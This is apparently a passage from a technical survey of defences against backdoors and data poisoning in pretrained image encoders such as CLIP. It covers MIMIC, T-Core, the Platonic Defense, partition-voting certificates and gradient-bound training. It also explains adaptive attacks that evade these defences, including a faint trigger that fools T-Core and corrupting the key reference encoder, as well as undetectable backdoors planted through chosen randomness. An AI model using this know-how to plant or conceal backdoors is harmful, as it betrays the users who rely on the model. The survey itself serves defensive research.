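Han and colleagues also tested an attack designed to make the backdoor's knowledge hard for MIMIC to distinguish from normal knowledge. Its success rate was only 33.29% before MIMIC was applied and 11.88% after. They argue that an attacker can't both hide a backdoor this way and keep it effective, since a backdoor has to make the encoder treat triggered images differently. MIMIC still lowered the attack's success rate when up to a quarter of the supposedly clean images were poisoned.

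These are good results, but all the encoders were small ResNet-18 networks pretrained on CIFAR-10 or STL10. For CLIP, 4% of the pretraining data would be 16 million image-caption pairs. A smaller share might be enough for a larger dataset, but Han and colleagues didn't test this.

### When the fine-tuning data is also suspect

MIMIC's user has a few thousand images that are mostly clean. Zhang and colleagues developed T-Core for users who have only an untrusted encoder and an untrusted set of labelled images, and who can't afford to train a whole network. They consider three threats:

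- The attacker poisons only the encoder.
- The attacker poisons only the fine-tuning data.
- The attacker poisons both, using the same trigger.

They also test a case in which two independent attackers poison the encoder and the data with different triggers. The user doesn't know which of these has happened, if any.

Most defences look for poisoned examples or neurons and remove them. T-Core looks for clean ones and builds on those, because it is easier to find a few examples that are almost certainly clean than to find every poisoned one. It has four stages:

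1. **Find a small seed set.** T-Core trains a head on all the data and examines each class at several layers of the network. It keeps the examples that belong to the largest cluster at every layer, and ranks them by how many of their nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. The top 1% become the seed set.
2. **Expand it.** T-Core trains the head on the remaining data while deliberately giving the seed examples wrong labels. This disrupts what the head has learned about clean images, so other clean examples end up with the highest losses. T-Core adds these to the trusted set, which grows to between 10% and 20% of the data.
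3. **Find clean channels in the encoder.** T-Core damages the classifier by changing only the encoder's normalisation layers, which rescale the features. It then learns how strongly to use each channel (one of the encoder's internal feature detectors) so that the classifier works again on the trusted examples. Channels that contribute little to this recovery are suspect.
4. **Retrain.** T-Core resets the suspect channels, about 10% of the total, and trains them together with a new head. It gradually adds the examples that the new model finds easiest to classify and stops at 90% of the data.

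In 212 of 225 tests, the seed set contained no poisoned examples. The whole procedure kept attack success rates below 10% for each of the three threats. For example, BadEncoder's success rate on traffic signs fell from 99.63% to 3.90%. Accuracy rose from 80.77% to 90.86% because retraining the suspect channels adapted them to the task. On CIFAR-10, T-Core took less than 20 minutes and used about 5 GB of graphics memory.

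No earlier method covers all of these threats, so Zhang and colleagues compared 14 earlier methods with the parts of T-Core that do the same job. Many of the methods failed because the user trains only the head. When a user trains a whole network on poisoned data, the poisoned examples tend to stand apart in feature space, but this separation fades when the encoder is frozen. In one test on CIFAR-10, the detector that found the most poisoned examples removed 72% of them, and a head trained on the remaining data still assigned the attacker's label to 76% of triggered images. Repair methods also did poorly. In a test on traffic signs with a small clean subset, a fine-tuning method called FT-SAM cut accuracy from about 80% to 22%, while T-Core's last stage kept it at about 78%.

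T-Core doesn't need a separate clean dataset, but clean examples must outnumber poisoned ones in every class. It also needs plenty of data. On STL10, which has only 5,000 labelled images, its accuracy was 55.23% against BadEncoder, compared with 76.58% for the undefended classifier.

Zhang and colleagues then designed an attack on the first stage. They optimised a faint pattern across the whole image to make triggered images resemble typical members of the target class at every layer T-Core examines. The table shows how the attack's success rate depended on the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

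| Largest change to a pixel | Success rate without T-Core | Success rate with T-Core | Poisoned examples in the seed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.71% | 5.65% | 0 |
| 8 | 96.08% | 13.42% | 1 |
| 12 | 96.51% | 21.49% | 4 |
| 16 | 96.75% | 92.52% | 38 |

Zhang and colleagues regard a change of 16 in a pixel's value as large, but it is only about 6% of the range. BadEncoder's white square changes individual pixels far more, though only in one corner. T-Core wrongly treats the 38 poisoned examples in the seed set as clean, and its later stages build on them. This attack targeted only the selection of clean data. An attacker who poisons the encoder might be able to hide the backdoor in channels that the user's task needs, which would make the third stage less effective.

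### Comparing the encoder with other encoders

Some users see only the encoder's outputs, for example when they get feature vectors from an online service. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares these outputs with those of other encoders. The method relies on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that large models trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways. If most encoders represent a picture as a panda and one represents it as a Rottweiler, that encoder may have a backdoor.

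Different encoders use different feature spaces, so the user can't compare their vectors directly. Let *z<sup>s</sup>* be the suspect encoder's vector for an image and *z*<sup>*r*<sub>1</sub></sup>, …, *z*<sup>*r<sub>K</sub>*</sup> the vectors from *K* reference encoders for the same image. A small network takes all of these vectors and converts them into vectors *h* in a common space. The energy score *E* is then given by

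$$-E(z^s, z^{r_1}, \dots, z^{r_K}) = \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(h^s, h^{r_k}) + \beta$$

where *α* > 0 and *β* are learned constants. Low energy means that the suspect encoder agrees with the references. To train the network, Chen and colleagues use matched sets, in which every vector comes from the same image, and mismatched sets, in which the suspect encoder's vector comes from a different image. Training lowers the energy of the first kind and raises that of the second. It requires no labels and no examples of the trigger.

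A second version of the network repairs the features. It learns to reconstruct the suspect encoder's vector from a noisy copy of it and the reference vectors. At test time, it moves a suspicious vector in small steps towards one that fits the reference vectors, and the head then classifies the result.

### What the Platonic Defense proves

Chen and colleagues prove two propositions about the energy score. The first concerns an ideal score *E*\*, based on the true probability of *z<sup>s</sup>* given the reference vectors. Under mild technical conditions, it satisfies

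$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*] \geq I(Z^s; Z^r)$$

The right side is the mutual information between the suspect encoder's features and the reference features, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The more information the two encoders' features share on clean images, the easier it is to tell matched sets from mismatched ones.

The second proposition applies to a score that someone has actually trained. Let *γ* be the gap between its two averages, and suppose that the scores in each group stay close to their average in a precise sense (they are sub-Gaussian with parameter *κ*). If the user puts the threshold halfway between the averages, the chance of accepting a mismatched set is at most

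$$\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

and the same bound applies to the chance of rejecting a matched one. For a 1% bound, the gap has to be about six times *κ*.

Chen and colleagues note that if all scores lie in some range [*a*, *b*], the condition on *κ* holds with *κ* = (*b* − *a*)/2. But the gap can't be larger than the range, so with this *κ* the bound can't fall below *e*<sup>−1/2</sup>, or about 61%. A useful guarantee would need evidence that the scores vary much less than their range allows.

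A more serious limitation is that both propositions concern mismatched sets, in which the suspect encoder's vector comes from an independently chosen image. With a triggered image, the attacker chooses where the features go. If the backdoor moves pictures of one dog breed to the features of a similar breed, the suspect encoder will still largely agree with the references, and the score may stay low. We need experiments to find out whether backdoors resemble random mismatches closely enough for the score to detect them.

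The repair mostly works in experiments. Chen and colleagues tested it against seven attacks on an image encoder, including BadEncoder, DRUPE and CTRL, using DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2 (a Google model similar to CLIP) as references. It reduced the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Noisy Alignment was harder to remove, with about 18% of attacks still succeeding. Training the detection and repair networks together cut this to 4.2%. For two attacks on CLIP, the average success rate fell to zero.

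### The need for trusted references

The references have to be clean. To test what happens when some are not, Chen and colleagues let an attacker who knew about the defence corrupt some of the four references they used. VLM2Vec and AIMv2 can also serve as image encoders.

| Corrupted references | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AIMv2 | 59.6% | 0.0% |
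| SigLIP2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and VLM2Vec | 52.8% | 0.5% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| All except SigLIP2 | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The defence relies much more on SigLIP2 than on the other references. Corrupting one of the four references can do more harm than corrupting three, so users can't judge their safety by counting the clean ones, as they could with a certified majority vote over encoders.

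Reference encoders are also less independent than they seem, because different developers may collect the same pictures and captions from the web. An attacker who poisons that data could affect several encoders at once. The references would then agree with the suspect encoder about the triggered image, and the energy would stay low.

A user who trusts DINOv2 and SigLIP2 could build the classifier on one of them instead of the suspect encoder. The defence makes more sense when the suspect encoder can handle inputs the references can't, such as medical scans. But then the encoders probably have less in common, which reduces the mutual information in the first proposition and makes disagreement weaker evidence of a backdoor.

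### Why a certificate can't use these results

A fine-tuning certificate requires the user's encoder to lead to the same label as a clean one, for the particular input and for every version of the fine-tuning data within the certified limit. None of these methods proves that. The 8.14% attack success rate after MIMIC's repair is an average over six combinations of pretraining dataset and task, all for BadEncoder with a white square as the trigger. It doesn't guarantee anything about a given image or a new attack, and it isn't the proven limit on feature changes that FCert would need.

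Better detectors won't catch every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test. Known attacks on encoders are much cruder, but attackers can adapt. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study of contrastive learning which found that existing defences are often insufficient against adaptive attacks.

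Cleaning an encoder with the fine-tuning data can invalidate a certificate. T-Core uses the labelled examples to decide which channels to reset. If the user runs it once and then trains 500 heads on the result, changing one example could change the encoder and therefore all 500 votes, so the voting proof would no longer hold.

The user could avoid this by running T-Core separately on each part of the data, so that one example still affects only one voter. But T-Core loses a lot of accuracy with 5,000 examples. Splitting 50,000 examples into parts of that size gives ten voters, and even a unanimous vote would certify a prediction against only four changes.

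It is simpler to clean the encoder with separate data, as MIMIC allows, then freeze it and certify the heads as usual. The certificate then holds for the cleaned encoder. The user must still assume that the cleaning worked, but has better grounds for this than for assuming that a downloaded encoder was never poisoned.

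## Could a certificate cover pretraining as well?

Cleaning an encoder leaves the user with an assumption, namely that the cleaning worked. A proof without that assumption has to allow for changes to the pretraining data *P* as well as the fine-tuning data *D*. If *A* is the pretraining procedure, the proof has to show

$$M(x; D', A(P')) = M(x; D, A(P)) \quad \text{for every } P' \in B_j(P) \text{ and } D' \in B_k(D).$$

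Fine-tuning certificates establish this only for *j* = 0. The voting proof fails at *j* = 1 because all the voters share one encoder. The obvious remedy is to give each voter its own encoder.

### One encoder per part

A developer could use a hash function to split the pretraining data into *S* parts, train an encoder on each part and build a head on each encoder. A changed pretraining example would then affect at most one vote, so the usual voting rule would apply again.

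The vote can tolerate *k* changes only if the winning class leads by at least 2*k* + 1 votes, which requires at least 2*k* + 1 encoders even when the vote is unanimous. For the backdoor that Carlini and Terzis planted with 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, this means 601 encoders, each trained on about 5,000 pairs, less than a sixth of a single batch in CLIP's training.

Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker poisons the same share of it. With *N* examples and a poisoned share *p*, the number to tolerate is *pN*, and the average part holds at most

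$$\frac{N}{2pN + 1} < \frac{1}{2p}$$

examples, however large *N* is. Here is the same calculation for some of the attacks on web data.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Encoders needed | Examples per encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one chosen picture | 3 of 3 million | 7 | 429,000 |
| CLIP, one chosen picture, using expired web addresses | 1,000 of 400 million | 2,001 | 200,000 |
| CLIP, backdoor | 300 of 3 million | 601 | 5,000 |
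| Images only, backdoor | 650 of 130,000 | 1,301 | 100 |
| Images only, one chosen picture | 500 of 50,500 | 1,001 | 50 |

The table assumes that each poisoned example reaches only one part. If the attacker alters an existing picture, its hash may change and move it to a second part. The developer can prevent this by hashing something the attacker can't edit, such as the picture's entry in the published list of addresses and captions.

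The numbers are more favorable if the attacker can supply only a fixed number of examples. Tolerating 300 poisoned pairs in 400 million requires 601 encoders, each trained on about 665,000 pairs. The largest language model that Souly and colleagues backdoored with 250 documents was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text among the 501 models needed to tolerate 250 poisoned documents would leave each with 519 million tokens. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with about 26 million parameters, far smaller than any in the study.

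The proof also makes the very pessimistic assumption that a single poisoned document is enough to control a model's vote. In Souly and colleagues' tests, even 100 were too few. If each small model also needed 250, an attacker would have to place 62,750 documents to control 251 of the 501 votes. But nobody has tested models this small, and a certificate can't include this extra protection unless someone proves it.

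Training 601 encoders on separate parts of the data needn't take more compute than training one on everything, since each example still goes to only one encoder. Prediction does take more compute. In the tool-calling experiment by Ghitu and Wicker, running 500 models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for the base model alone. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

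The fine-tuning data needs splitting too. If all the heads train on the same labelled images, one bad image could still affect every vote. The user can give each encoder its own part of the labelled data, so that a change to either dataset affects at most one vote, and the condition becomes

$$V_1 - V_2 \geq 2(j + k) + 1.$$

With 5,000 labelled images and 601 encoders, each head would have about eight images to learn from.

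### A small test

Liu and colleagues tried an ensemble of encoders against PoisonedEncoder, their own attack. They drew 100 random samples of 500 pretraining images, trained a SimCLR encoder on each, and took a majority vote among the classifiers built on those encoders. The attack's success rate on STL10 fell from 80% to zero, but accuracy fell from 71.5% to 43.1%. With Tiny-ImageNet as the pretraining data, the attack again failed every time, and accuracy fell from 63.7% to 41.5%.

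Liu and colleagues point out that such an ensemble has a provable guarantee when the number of poisoned images is small enough, but they report no certified sizes. The guarantee could not have covered their attack, which added 500 images. For samples of 500 from about 50,000 images, the bagging condition allows at most about 70 changed images, even if every encoder agrees. With 500 poisoned images, more than 99% of the samples would have contained at least one, and the average sample would have contained about five.

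The ensemble therefore stopped an attack far beyond what it could certify. With only ten trials, though, the attack's true success rate could be well above zero. The encoders may also have resisted the attack because they learned so little. In a separate study, an ensemble of networks trained from scratch on STL10's labelled images reached 55.9% accuracy without pretraining. The settings differ, but the comparison suggests that pretraining on 500 images at a time may be worse than not pretraining.

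### Is there a better way to use the same data?

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that there is limited room for a better defence to tolerate more poison without such small parts. For an input *x*<sub>0</sub>, let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples from which some plausible learning method labels it correctly with a fixed probability *τ*. They conjecture that, whatever method a defender uses on *N* examples, an attacker can reduce the chance of a correct label to that of a random guess by changing an average of *N*/*n* examples, up to a constant factor.

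The reasoning behind it compares two possible worlds, *U* and *V*, in which the data looks similar but the right label for *x*<sub>0</sub> is different. Let *δ* be the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Wang and colleagues prove two things:

- A learner needs at least *τ*/*δ* clean examples before its chance of giving a particular answer can differ by *τ* between the two worlds.
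- An attacker can make *N* examples from *U* look exactly like *N* examples from *V* by changing *δN* of them on average.

If *δ* is 0.001 and *τ* is 0.5, the learner needs at least 500 clean examples, and an attacker facing a million examples has to change about 1,000. If *δ* is smaller, the learner needs more clean examples and the attacker has to change fewer of the million.

Wang and colleagues prove the full conjecture for three simple kinds of task. In the first, the points in each class follow a normal distribution. In the second, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner can only memorise their labels. In the third and easiest, a perfect pretrained encoder already groups the inputs by class, so the learner only has to learn each group's label. There *n* is of the order of the number of classes, which helps explain why certificates on CLIP's features are so large. But in this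 case *N* counts only the labelled examples, and the attacker cannot poison the encoder.

For pretraining, *N* would be CLIP's 400 million pairs, and *n* the number needed to learn a usable encoder. If *n* were a million, the limit under the conjecture would be on the order of 400 poisoned pairs. Splitting the data into 400 parts of a million pairs each would tolerate up to 199 poisoned pairs, which is the same order. This is only a rough guide, because Wang and colleagues state the conjecture for labelled classification, not contrastive learning.

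If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the voters use the most data-efficient learning method, and the way to improve it is to learn more from less data. Wang and colleagues did this with standard automatic methods for varying the training images. On CIFAR-10, their networks reached the same accuracy with half the data, and the ensemble tolerated about twice as many changes. On traffic signs, they needed between a quarter and a third of the data, and the ensemble tolerated more than three times as many changes. Pretraining would need a far larger gain for 5,000 pairs to replace CLIP's 400 million.

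*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture can overstate how much an attack lowers a model's overall accuracy, because the attacker may need different poison for different test inputs and can't always use all of that poison at once. This objection doesn't affect the limit for a single prediction, which is what a poisoning certificate covers.

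### Votes across suppliers

*10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes a security flaw in a pretrained model as a single point of failure for everything built on it. A user could avoid relying on one encoder by using several from different suppliers. Each encoder would still be pretrained on a full dataset, which avoids the worst drawback of partitioning the data.

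Suppose a user downloads five encoders, divides the labelled data into 100 disjoint parts, and trains 20 heads on each encoder. A bad fine-tuning example can corrupt one vote, while a bad encoder can corrupt 20. With *m* heads per encoder, the label is safe against *b* bad encoders and *k* bad fine-tuning examples together whenever

$$V_1 - V_2 \geq 2(bm + k) + 1.$$

A lead of 70 therefore tolerates 34 bad fine-tuning examples if all the encoders are clean, or one bad encoder plus 14 bad examples. The table shows how many bad fine-tuning examples two leads tolerate.

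| Lead out of 100 votes | All encoders clean | One bad encoder | Two bad encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 34 | 14 | No guarantee |
| 100 | 49 | 29 | 9 |

The proof doesn't depend on how an encoder was compromised, so it covers edited weights as well as poisoned pretraining data. The user also doesn't need to know which encoder is compromised. Each encoder has exactly 20 votes, so all have equal influence, unlike the reference encoders in the Platonic Defense.

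With 5,000 labelled images, each head would train on 50, which was enough for accurate ensembles on CLIP. The user could instead divide the data into 20 parts and train a head on each part with each of the five encoders, giving each head 250 images. But one bad example could then corrupt five votes, so a lead of 70 votes would withstand only six bad examples, or one bad encoder and three bad examples. Either way, a weak encoder reduces the lead, so the user needs several good encoders for the same task.

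No published work appears to test such a certificate on image encoders. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) offers the nearest equivalent, for generative models. It combines *k* models so that the risk is comparable to that of the safest *s* of them, and the user doesn't need to know which those are. The algorithm draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all *k*. After a set number of rejections, it gives no answer.

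Suppose two of five models have a backdoor and always produce the attacker's output after a trigger, while the other three never do. With *s* = 3, the three lowest probabilities are all zero, so the algorithm never accepts that output. A classifier could likewise decline to give a label when its encoders disagree.

### Different suppliers, same web pages

The vote across suppliers replaces the clean-backbone assumption with a weaker one, that at most one or two of the encoders are bad. That assumption is reasonable against someone who tampers with one supplier's file. It is much less safe against poisoned web data because, as with the Platonic Defense's references, one attacker's pictures can reach several suppliers and push the number of bad encoders past the proof's limit.

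Even though poisoning doesn't work on every model, voting across encoders adds little protection. Suppose three poisoned pairs reach all five suppliers, and each encoder independently has a 40% chance of learning the false association, the success rate that Carlini and Terzis measured. At least three of the five encoders will then learn it 32% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 40% risk of using one.

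Encoders can share a flaw in other ways. If one supplier started from another's weights, both encoders may contain the same backdoor, and the user should count them as one. Using encoders trained by different methods may help, since false captions don't affect an encoder trained only on images. An attacker would then need a second set of poisoned examples, but could post both sets.

### Putting bounds on the training run

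Another approach uses a single model and calculates how far poisoned data could have moved its weights. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training, which tracks the value of each weight from ordinary training along with a lower bound *θ<sub>L</sub>* and an upper bound *θ<sub>U</sub>*. All three start at the same initial value.

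For each batch, the method calculates the smallest and largest average gradient, Δ<sub>*L*</sub> and Δ<sub>*U*</sub>, that the weight could receive. It allows for up to *n* poisoned examples in this batch, and for the effect of earlier poison on the other weights. With learning rate *α*, it then updates the bounds:

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha \Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha \Delta_L$$

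After training, the bounds contain the true weights under any allowed poisoning. A prediction is safe if, over all weights within the bounds, the lowest score for its class is at least as high as the highest score for any other class.

If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training has to clip gradients to limit how much any one example can contribute. Suppose clipping keeps each example's gradient for a weight between −1 and 1, the batch has 100 examples and the learning rate is 0.1. Replacing one example can change the average gradient by at most 0.02 and the weight by 0.002. If the attacker replaces one example in every batch, the weight can shift by up to 2 in either direction over 1,000 batches. The real bounds grow faster, because uncertainty about the weights makes the clean examples' gradients uncertain too.

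The method bounds the worst case for each weight separately, although no single poisoned dataset could produce all of those worst cases at once. The bounds also tend to loosen exponentially with network depth, and they are weaker for problems with many classes. Useful guarantees often require larger batches or shorter training than usual. In return, the method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

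In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) measured how loose the bounds can be. They trained a ten-parameter model on 128 points and allowed the attacker to flip one label. The simple bounds took 2.2 seconds to compute and had a total width of 339.7. An exact optimisation took 54 minutes and reduced the total width to 15.3. For each parameter, some label flip reached the exact limit. One of the CLIP models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned had 30 million parameters, so an exact calculation for an encoder is far from feasible.

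Sosnin and colleagues compared the faster method with partition voting on MNIST, using flipped labels as the attack. The faster method produced its certificates in seconds, while training 3,000 voters for partition voting took about 20 hours, but partition voting gave stronger guarantees in every setting.

Their medical experiment more closely resembles the use of a pretrained encoder. They trained a tiny network, with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units, to separate normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. This training left out scans that show drusen, a type of deposit under the retina. They then added the drusen scans and fine-tuned only the dense layer, with 3,000 drusen scans in each batch of 6,000.

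With about 600 wrong labels allowed per batch, certified accuracy fell to its level before fine-tuning. Guarantees against backdoors were much weaker. Even with no poisoned training data, allowing a change of 0.009 in each pixel of the test image brought certified accuracy below 50%. The attacker in these tests can alter only the drusen scans used for fine-tuning, so the results still rely on the clean-backbone assumption. An experiment on steering a car relies on it too, because Sosnin and colleagues pretrained on five videos and allowed poisoned labels only in a sixth video.

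In principle, the method could cover both stages. A developer could calculate bounds on the encoder's weights during pretraining and start fine-tuning from those bounds instead of fixed weights. The bounds would also limit how far any feature vector could move, which is the missing step in extending FCert's proof to a poisoned encoder.

Contrastive learning is another obstacle. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the loss can be calculated separately for each example, so that a poisoned example directly affects only its own gradient. In SimCLR and CLIP, the loss compares examples with each other, so one poisoned image can change all the gradients in its batch, which the published bounds don't account for.

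Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their method with voting. If someone could prove that each encoder's vote withstands *t* changes to its part of the data, an attacker would need *t* + 1 changes to corrupt one vote. The condition would become

$$V_1 - V_2 \geq 2\left\lfloor \frac{k}{t+1} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

With *t* = 9, tolerating 300 poisoned pairs would take 61 encoders instead of 601, and each could train on about 49,000 pairs. That is still very little for CLIP, and nobody seems to have proved such a bound for any contrastive encoder.

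Byzantine robust aggregation, a related technique, replaces the average gradient with a combination that a minority of extreme gradients can't move far. It limits the error at each step but doesn't by itself show that a finished classifier's label would stay the same. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) notes that modern networks' gradients typically have more than 2<sup>30</sup> dimensions, and that some aggregators' error limits are so loose that real attacks succeed within them.

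### Proving where the weights came from

Proofs about pretraining data don't cover a supplier who edits the weights afterwards, as in BadEncoder. Cryptography can help here.

The simplest tool is a digital signature. The publisher signs the encoder file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the publisher signed exactly that file. Unlike a checksum on a website, the signature still works if an attacker takes over the site, as long as the private key stays secret. Publishers can sign an encoder of any size today. But a signature, like a checksum, doesn't show how the publisher made the file.

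Verifiable training aims to fill that gap. Before training, the developer publishes cryptographic hashes of the dataset and the code, so that neither can be swapped later without detection. Afterwards, an auditor repeats some or all of the training steps, or checks a mathematical proof that the developer carried them out correctly. If the check covers the whole run, it rules out later edits to the weights. Users of existing encoders often can't repeat the training because the data hasn't been released, as is the case with OpenAI's CLIP.

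The check also has to cover randomness, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that, for certain methods that learn from random features, a dishonest trainer can use exactly the prescribed data and algorithm and still plant an undetectable backdoor by choosing the random numbers. The developer should therefore fix the dataset and code first, then take the random numbers from a source that nobody controls.

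Even a complete check shows only that the encoder was trained on a particular dataset. If that dataset contains 300 poisoned pairs, an honest developer can follow the training procedure correctly and still publish a backdoored encoder with a valid proof of training.
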